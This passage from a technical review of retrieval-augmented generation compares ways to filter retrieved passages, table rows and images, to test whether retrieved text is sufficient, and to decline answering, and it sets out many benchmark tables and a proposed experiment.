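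| Question set | No passage | Top result, no check | Top result, checked | Random passage, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 27.7 |

With the check, retrieval did negligible harm, even when the passage was random. But the check also removed much of the benefit. On 2WikiMQA, retrieval added 21 points without the check and only 7 with it.

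Multi-step questions are affected most because the text has to support every intermediate answer as well as the final one. If the check accepts a good step 80% of the time, it accepts three good steps only about half the time. Yoran and colleagues also read cases where the check rejected an answer that retrieval had made correct. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong. In many of the others, the generator had combined the passage with knowledge from its training, so the passage alone did not support the answer.

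The check also can't detect an outdated entry, because an old row for Valero fully supports the old address.

### Grading each entry

A finer filter judges the entries one at a time. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a grader with 770 million parameters to score the relevance of each retrieved passage from −1 to 1. The training labels came from PopQA, a dataset of questions about people and things that records which Wikipedia article each question is about. Passages from that article were the relevant examples, and other passages from the search results were the irrelevant ones.

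The system then does one of three things:

- If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, it keeps the retrieved text.
- If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all and searches the web.
- In between, it uses both.

Whenever it keeps text, it also cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, grades each strip and drops the weak ones. The table gives accuracy on PopQA for Llama 2 7B and for a version that earlier researchers had trained to judge passages itself:

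| System | Llama 2 7B | Version trained to judge passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary RAG with web search added | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Corrective RAG without strip filtering | 49.8% | 54.2% |

Without Corrective RAG's strip filtering, Llama 2 did slightly worse than with ordinary RAG, so most of the gain seems to come from cutting text inside passages. Removing any one of the method's three actions lowered the score by at most 1.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, Corrective RAG raised Llama 2's scores by 3 to 11 points. It took 0.51 seconds to generate an answer instead of 0.36, not counting the searches.

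These results are from early 2024, but a later reproduction found a similar gain. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, kept the original grader and used Phi-3-mini as the generator. Accuracy on PopQA rose from 51.4% to 54.4%. The ordinary system received only the top-ranked passage, so some of this gain may come from having more passages to choose from. On multiple-choice science questions, the gain was only 0.4 points.

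Yalavarthi also examined which words drive the grader's scores. For a question about the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden, the word "Henry" raised the score of the article about him and lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. The analysis covers only nine examples, but it fits with the grader being undecided on 88.3% of the science questions, which rarely name a person. A grader that mostly matches names would reject Warkworth House when the user asks for A and B Guesthouse, and would probably keep a passage about Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln.

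Systems that already have a reranker can use its scores in the same way, by setting a cut-off. *DynaRAG* (2026) compares the highest score with a fixed threshold to decide whether the passages suffice, and notes that the best threshold may vary by subject. *CAS* (2026) varies the number of passages instead. It turns the scores into shares with softmax, then keeps passages in order from the highest share until their total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would leave one passage, because the first has 84% of the total. Scores of 3, 3 and 0 would leave two, because the first two have 49% each.

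### Keeping only the useful sentences

A gold passage can contain distractors of its own, such as the date of a different event. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a model to read the question and the retrieved passages and write out only the useful part. They call the method FILCO. Nobody had marked the useful sentences, so they picked one sentence per training question with one of three rules:

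- **String match:** the first sentence that contains the answer.
- **Word overlap:** the sentence that shares the most words with the answer, or with the claim when the task is to check one.
- **Effect on the generator:** the sentence that most raises the probability of the right output.

The rules can select different sentences. For the claim that people began to domesticate the horse around 2000 BCE, word overlap picks a sentence about chariot burials from 2000 BCE, which seems to support the claim. The third rule picks the sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BCE, which refutes it. String match worked best for short factual answers, word overlap for dialogue, and the third rule for fact-checking and multi-step questions.

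The table compares three versions of FLAN-T5 XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, each with the top five passages. The scores run from 0 to 100, with a different measure for some tasks:

| Task | All text | Whole passages filtered | Sentences filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.6 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step) | 61.5 | 62.3 | 65.0 |
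| ELI5 (long answers) | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 88.0 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.0 |

Filtering sentences beat filtering passages on all six tasks, though only Natural Questions improved by more than four points over the unfiltered text. Dialogue improved by 1.2 points. Using one filtered passage instead of five raised the dialogue score to 68.3, so the filter did not remove all the harm from the extra passages.

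Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator on filtered text. Their results therefore don't show what the filter would do for a closed model.

In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) tested a sentence filter with generators they had not retrained. To make training labels, they had Llama 3 8B answer questions from single passages and cite the sentences it used. Cited sentences counted as relevant, and if the model replied that the passage held no answer, every sentence counted as irrelevant. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels. This model keeps a sentence if it marks more than half of the sentence's tokens as relevant, so it can keep the whole passage or none of it.

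The same model also reranks the passages, so filtering adds almost no computation to a system that already uses a reranker. On seven question sets, from Wikipedia trivia to course syllabuses, the model removed 50 to 80% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy. Generation was about twice as fast for large batches of questions. Accuracy improved on some sets, including PopQA, but the main gain is in speed. Chirkova and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to generate the answers in the main tests because it relies heavily on its input.

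The filter sometimes missed a useful sentence at the very start or end of a passage. It also processes one passage at a time, so it can't detect that two passages give different addresses for Valero. *XProvence* (2026) extends the method to other languages.

### Cutting a table down

Filtering a table means choosing rows and columns instead of sentences. To tell whether the gas station is nearer than the hospital, the in-car assistant needs two rows and three columns (place, type and distance). That is 6 of the table's 40 cells, and none of them holds an address that the model could attach to the wrong place. Choosing columns helps less when the driver wants an address, because the address column must be kept and every row has an address.

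Cao and Liu do this by prompting, with no training. The language model ranks the columns by relevance and picks some, then writes a database query to select the rows. This step added less than two points to their system's accuracy.

The main risk is that the model keeps only the row it expects to hold the answer. If a table lists two grocery stores, finding the nearest one requires both rows, even though only one appears in the answer. *TabScope* (2026) therefore prompts the model to keep enough rows to carry out the operation and verify the result. The model then checks the smaller table once and can add missing rows or columns.

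Developers can also train a model to choose which table cells to keep. *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA* (2026) trains one on correct sequences of pruning steps. Among 100 questions that the resulting system got wrong, wrong rows caused 5 failures and wrong columns caused 2, so most of its errors had other causes.

### Deciding whether the text can answer the question

If the right entry is missing, removing distractors can't produce an answer, and the best reply may be that the system doesn't know. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. This makes the test usable in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer yet.

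For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. By the same definition, two Valero rows with different streets are insufficient unless something shows which is current. A single outdated row counts as sufficient, so this check can't catch it either.

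Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for searching the text for the known answer.

A system that declined whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested correctly answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap in the text from memory.

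They therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the generator's own estimate of its confidence. The system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers was up to 2 to 10% higher than with confidence alone, depending on the model and question set. The label did not improve results for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

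### Declining when distractors are present

Text that passes a sufficiency test can still contain distractors, such as four similar passages beside the gold one. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) handles missing evidence and distraction separately. The first model, the Sieve, takes the question and all five retrieved documents and predicts whether a misleading document accompanies the gold one. If so, the system declines to answer without calling the generator. Otherwise the documents go to the Sage, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to answer or to report that the evidence is missing. The Sieve has 149 million parameters, about 1/54 as many as the Sage.

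Won and colleagues made three kinds of misleading document. If the right answer is that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building, a conflicting document names Taipei 101 instead, and a negated document denies that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest. An adversarial document describes a different subject in similar terms and contradicts nothing. The Sieve was trained on 418 sets of documents without any of these distractors and 396 with a conflicting document, but none with a negated or adversarial one.

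They first measured the harm each kind does to an ordinary language model. Changing one document had these effects on accuracy:

| Question set | Questions | Original documents | One conflicting | One adversarial | One negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 327 | 32.42% | 24.46% | 29.97% | 54.74% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 57 | 35.09% | 22.81% | 24.56% | 49.12% |

The MedQA losses are seven and six questions, so they could be partly chance. The 8-point loss from conflicting documents on Natural Questions is better evidence. Negated documents raised accuracy, probably because they repeat the right name, which a model will still give if it overlooks the word "not".

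The full system then faced a mix of answerable questions, questions without evidence and questions with a misleading document. Its score counts a right answer to an answerable question or a refusal on any of the others. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of questions of each kind, on the assumption that any refusal counts:

| Version | Natural Questions (Google results) | RealtimeQA (news) |
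|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without training | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Sage only | 66.4% | 53.5% |
| Sieve with untrained Llama 3 | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Sieve and Sage | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Declining every question | 77.4% | 81.8% |

The Sieve alone achieves most of the gain, so it could be useful in front of a closed model. But the scores are weak evidence of usefulness, because more than three quarters of the questions in each set should be refused, and a system that never answered would score about as well as the full system.

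The error counts on MedQA are more informative. Sieve and Sage gave 140 wrong answers, while DTA-chatQA, an earlier system that trains the generator itself to decline to answer, gave 319. Sieve and Sage also gave fewer right answers, about 46 instead of 54, but in medicine that may be a good trade for fewer errors. It was faster too, at 323 milliseconds per question instead of 502.

When the Sieve flags a set, the system can leave out each of the five documents in turn and check the remaining four instead of declining to answer. On 113 flagged questions from the Natural Questions set, passing the cleaned set to the Sage raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. This works if one document is misleading. With two, every set of four still contains at least one of them, so the system would have to leave out two at a time.

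The method may also be poorly suited to ordinary retrieval. The misleading documents are artificial, and performance on Natural Questions fell from 79.6% to about 67% when the number of documents changed from five to three or seven. In the hotel dialogue, three of the retrieved rows resemble A and B Guesthouse without contradicting it, much like adversarial documents. If the Sieve flagged them, the assistant would decline a question it could answer from its table.

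### What a filter keeps and loses

Raising a filter's cut-off removes more distractors but can also lose more gold entries. Developers can limit the share of gold entries lost in advance with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a sample of questions with known gold entries. With 200 such questions, each with one gold entry, a filter that keeps every entry scoring at least as high as the tenth-lowest-scoring gold entry will keep a new question's gold entry at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the sample.

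*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) applied this method to retrieved snippets and cut the text to between a third and a half of its original length. On a news collection, strict filtering improved factual accuracy and moderate filtering kept it level. The guarantee covers which entries stay but, as *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, not the verdict a system draws from them.

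Suppose that such a filter keeps 95% of gold entries and removes 80% of distractors, and that the retriever returns one gold entry among ten. On average, 0.95 gold entries and 1.8 of the nine distractors remain. The gold share of the input rises from 10% to about 35%. If the filter judges each entry independently, the possible outcomes are:

| What the generator receives | Share of questions |
|---|---|
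| The gold entry alone | 12.8% |
| The gold entry and at least one distractor | 82.2% |
| Only distractors | 4.3% |
| Nothing | 0.7% |

After filtering, four in five questions still reach the generator with a distractor, and one in twenty has lost its gold entry. Questions that need several entries are more likely to lose one. The filter keeps both gold entries 90% of the time when a question needs two, but keeps all of them only 81% of the time when it needs four.

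The few distractors left after filtering can still receive most of the attention. In the softmax example with only hard distractors, the gold entry received 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%, of the attention. Removing 80% of the distractors leaves 4 and raises the gold entry's share to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The 4 distractors receive the other 80%.

Whether the exchange pays depends on how much the distractors were hurting. Let a be the accuracy without the filter, a′ the accuracy when the filter has kept the gold entry, and m the accuracy when it has lost it. The filter helps if

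$$0.95\,a' + 0.05\,m > a$$

With a = 60% and m = 10%, a′ has to be at least 62.6%. A small model that loses 14 points to a single hard distractor should easily reach that. In the test with long documents, Gemini-3.5-flash scored 72.6% with four hard distractors and 73.3% with none. With the same m, it would need 75.9% to break even, so this filter would make its answers worse.

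## Comparing the remedies: does cleaner retrieval produce consistent text?

Training the retriever, training the generator and filtering retrieved entries before generation all aim to prevent answers based on the wrong entry. They rest on different assumptions about why errors remain after the gold entry has reached the generator. If neighbouring entries cause most of these errors, a better retriever or a filter can help by removing those entries. If the generator would have failed even with the gold entry alone, cleaner input won't help, and the generator has to improve.

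### Finding the entry and using it

Let r be the chance that the retriever returns the gold entry, u the chance that the generator then answers correctly, and m the chance that it answers correctly without the entry. The overall chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = r\,u + (1 - r)\,m$$

With r = 0.8, u = 0.6 and m = 0.1, the system is right 50% of the time. Raising r to 0.9 gives 55%, and raising u to 0.7 instead gives 58%. But r and u are linked, because a larger K can raise r while also bringing in more distractors, which can lower u. If r rises to 0.9 but u falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 46%.

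A filter can raise u but never r, since it can only remove gold entries, not add them. A better retriever can raise both. Generator training raises u, and it is the only one of the three that can also fix errors the generator makes even when given only the gold entry.

Muthyam recorded how often the answer text reached the prompt and how often the reply matched the answer exactly. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough estimate of u:

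| K | Answer text in the prompt | Exact answers | Estimate of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.9% | 45.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 48.1% | 64% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 40.8% | 52% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 36.7% | 46% |

If u had stayed at 65%, the system would have given exact answers to about 52% of questions at K = 5. Some of the fall may come from the generator's 512-token limit.

Some generators also fail when the gold passage is their only context, and neither a filter nor a better retriever can fix these errors. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 such failures from models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. In 61% of the largest model's failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, the model declined to answer although the passage contained the answer.

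*TaSR-RAG* (2026), which describes a system that splits a question into steps, also traces most errors to the generator. In a manual check of errors where the evidence was among the retrieved candidates, 64.5% arose after retrieval and reranking. However, some of these came from noisy evidence that led the model along a plausible but wrong chain of facts, so distractors may still be partly to blame.

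Retrieval matters more in other settings. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), systems using one strong retriever were 18% more accurate than the average system, and poor retrieval was associated with more invented facts. With the strong retriever, the generator caused a larger share of the remaining errors, as the formula predicts when r approaches 1.

### Six retrievers and three generators

Shen and colleagues tested whether better retrieval leads to better dialogue replies. They chose entries from the pooled MultiWOZ knowledge base in six ways and passed them to three generators: Q-TOD, ChatGPT and FiD, which encodes each entry separately. Entity F1 did not consistently rise with retrieval recall. Q-TOD and FiD did worse with the "oracle" entries, which always include the gold one, than with entries from a weak retriever.

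Wan, Shen and colleagues (2023) had run a similar comparison with one generator in *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, which introduced MAKER. Chen and colleagues reprinted those results and added their own retriever, ReAL. The table combines the comparisons but leaves out Entity F1 for Shen and colleagues' test because they report it only as a graph.

| Source of the entries | Recall@7, Shen and colleagues | Recall@7, Wan and Chen | Entity F1, Wan and Chen |
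|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 75.51 | 26.32 | 45.56 |
| Count of matching values | 88.66 | 75.94 | 48.00 |
| Retriever trained on string-matched labels | 91.39 | 82.71 | 48.77 |
| MAKER | – | 86.47 | 49.05 |
| ReAL | – | 92.44 | 53.26 |
| MK-TOD | 92.74 | – | – |
| Q-TOD | 92.97 | – | – |
| "Oracle" | 100 | 100 | 51.45 |

Replacing keyword search with the oracle raises recall by 74 points but Entity F1 by only 6. This is probably partly because a generator can copy many values from the conversation, such as the name of a hotel the user asked for, so replies can score fairly well even when the retriever misses the gold entry.

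The word "oracle" is misleading here because it means the dialogue's own seven entries, as in the small setting. One is the gold entry, but the other six may be just as cheap and in the same part of town. The oracle thus has perfect recall but may also have the hardest distractors in the test. None of these comparisons includes a test with the gold entry alone, so they don't show how the generator would do with clean retrieval.

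Chen and colleagues think these similar entries explain why ReAL beat the oracle. That is plausible, but ReAL leads by only 1.8 points, and the two results come from different experiments. Chen and colleagues had to guess which size of T5 Wan and colleagues had used. MAKER scores 49.05 in this comparison and 50.87 in its main results, a gap as large as ReAL's lead.

Recall also isn't comparable between the two tests, since keyword search finds 76% of the needed entries in one and 26% in the other. Shen and colleagues' six retrievers cover the range unevenly, with four of them between 88.66 and 92.97.

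Removing parts of MAKER gives better evidence that neighbouring entries do harm. In the small setting, where the retriever can't miss the gold entry, Entity F1 fell from 53.68 to 50.67 without the part that selects entries, and to 51.76 without the part that selects columns. Choosing well among seven suitable entries therefore added about three points.

Filtering too strictly can also hurt. On the pooled base, MAKER scored 46.89 when it kept a fixed number of columns, lower than the 48.55 it scored when it kept all of them. It scored 50.87 when it kept every column above a threshold.

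Shen and colleagues found that Entity F1 followed recall more closely when the generator received their rank and confidence labels. However, their oracle labels marked the gold entry as first with high confidence and every other entry as low confidence, which identified the entry the generator should use. No deployed retriever could do that reliably, so the closer match is partly a result of the test setup.

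These results suggest that Recall@7 alone is a poor target for training retrievers, because it does not depend on whether the gold entry ranks first or seventh, or on how closely the other six entries resemble it.

### Cutting down a long input

A filter both removes distractors and shortens the input. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these effects with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on four question sets. One series started at about 131,000 tokens, with 80% hard distractors and 20% random ones, and they removed only hard ones. The other series had the opposite mix, and they removed only random ones. Both ended at 27,000 tokens.

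Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, whichever kind of passage was removed, until the input was down to 47,000 tokens. Below that length, removing hard distractors worked better. The advantage was clear at 27,000 tokens, when only 3% of the remaining distractors were hard, compared with 97% in the other series.

In a further test, Gao and colleagues shortened the input while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20, 50 or 80%. Accuracy improved as the input shrank, and at a given length it was largely the same for all three shares. They concluded that most of the gain from filtering comes from a shorter context, and that removing hard distractors helps only when almost none remain.

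This seems to contradict Liu, who found that tens of thousands of tokens of neutral text did not hurt a small model's performance, but the two tests differed. Liu kept the length fixed and changed the content, while Gao and colleagues removed whole passages. When they cut an input with 20% hard distractors from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens, they also removed about four-fifths of the hard distractors. By their softmax formula, the gold passage should then receive more attention, so the test can't show that length alone was responsible.

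Their other results allow a fairer comparison with Liu's. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that people had typed into Google, with one gold passage and a single kind of added text:

| Model | Added text | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated filler | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random passages | 88.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
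| Llama 3.1 8B | Hard distractors | 82.5 | 73.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Repeated filler | 84.5 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random passages | 78.5 | 74.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard distractors | 74.0 | 55.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Repeated filler | 93.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Random passages | 94.0 | 89.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Hard distractors | 88.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 |

Llama and the 80-billion-parameter model lost at most two points to repeated filler, which agrees with Liu. Both lost far more as hard distractors accumulated. Qwen2.5 7B, however, had lost 9.5 points to filler by 32,000 tokens, a length at which Liu's even smaller Qwen model lost nothing. The task may explain the difference, since Liu's model had to repeat a four-digit code from a one-line statement, while the models here had to find an answer inside a passage. Length alone can therefore do harm, but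 the amount depends on the model and the task.

Gao and colleagues advise developers to keep hard distractors out at the search stage instead of filtering them afterwards, but their experiments don't support preferring either, since the generator receives the same text whichever component removed the rest. The experiments do show that, in very long inputs, removing some of the hard distractors helps little more than removing any other passages. A dialogue system that passes seven entries to its generator has much shorter inputs, so it has less to gain from shortening them.

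### Choosing the right image and still answering wrongly

None of these text experiments separates choosing the right entry from answering with it. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does so with images. It tested three open models on 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about one image, with up to five other images that did not contain the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over five benchmarks. The stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation of the answer options.

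| Input | Average over orders | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant image alone | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| With five other images | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| With five others, prompt names the relevant image | 69.7% | 45.6% |
| With five others, model first picks an image | 68.8% | 44.4% |
| Model picks an image, the rest removed | 76.7% | 66.9% |

With five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image in 82 to 99% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Yet naming the image recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost on the average score. Even when the model picked correctly, it recovered only a quarter of the loss if the other images stayed in the input. Removing those images after a correct choice fully restored accuracy.

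The comparison is flawed because the prompt that names the relevant image is also worded differently. With just one distractor, the strict score was 64.9% with the ordinary prompt and 52.5% with the prompt that names the image. So the new wording probably lowered scores by itself, which would hide some of the benefit of naming the image.

Huynh and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by blocking the question's attention to the distractor images in nine of the model's middle layers. This corrected 47% of the answers that the distractors had made wrong and spoiled only 5% of the answers that had been right. The irrelevant images were therefore interfering with the answer itself.

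Length explains little of the damage. When black images of the same size replaced the distractors, the average loss across the three models was 3.2 points instead of 13.3.

These results favour removing distractors over merely pointing to the right entry. They may also help explain why Shen and colleagues' rank labels improved ChatGPT's replies only modestly. But filtering can make results worse when the model often picks the wrong entry. Another model in the test, LLaVA-OneVision, picked the right image in only 26 to 34% of cases with five distractors, and removing the images it didn't pick gave worse results than leaving them all in.

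Training a model to handle distractors worked about as well as removing them. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on questions with up to eight distractor images, penalising it when its answer probabilities moved away from those it gave for the relevant image alone. Its strict score with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 67.0%, compared with 66.9% for the untrained model with the other images removed. Fine-tuning without the penalty gave 64.1%. Distractors still lowered the trained model's score by almost 8 points, because its score on single images also rose, from 70.7% to 74.8%.

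Huynh and colleagues did not test the trained model with the other images removed. Their distractors also did not contradict anything, so they are more like the hospital row than a second address for Valero. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to text.

### An experiment that would decide between them

No study described here has tested all three remedies on one generator. The earlier work on Sieve and Sage comes closest. It compared a filter and a trained generator, separately and together, but mostly on questions the system should have refused.

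A decisive test would use one generator, one knowledge base and one set of questions with human-marked gold entries. It would compare eight versions of the system, covering every combination of retriever training, generator training and filtering. The first search would return the same candidates for every version. All versions would have the same training budget and the same limit on response time, including the time the filter takes to run.

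Tests of a filter should control separately for input length. In one run, neutral text would replace whatever the filter removed, keeping all inputs the same length. In another, the input would shrink as it does in practice. The difference in results would show how much of the filter's benefit comes from shorter input.

Running the generator once with only the gold entry and once with six similar entries added would show how much removing distractors could help. If the untrained generator did almost equally well in both runs, the similar entries would be doing little harm, and a better retriever could help only by finding more gold entries. If the gap were large, comparing the eight versions would show which remedy closes it. A filter that added several points to a trained generator's score would be catching errors that training misses. If it added nothing, it would probably be correcting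 errors that training already fixes.

Some questions should depend on entries edited after training, such as a new address for Valero. Otherwise a generator that has learned to rely on its memory could look robust. The results should include r, u and entity consistency separately, because a gain in one can offset a loss in another in a single Entity F1 score.

The test would also have to be larger than the usual ones. Many remedies in dialogue gain only one to three points of Entity F1, and the MultiWOZ test set has 711 turns. If about half the replies were right, detecting a two-point difference between two separate groups would take roughly 10,000 replies in each. Using the same questions for every version would reduce that number, but probably not to 711.
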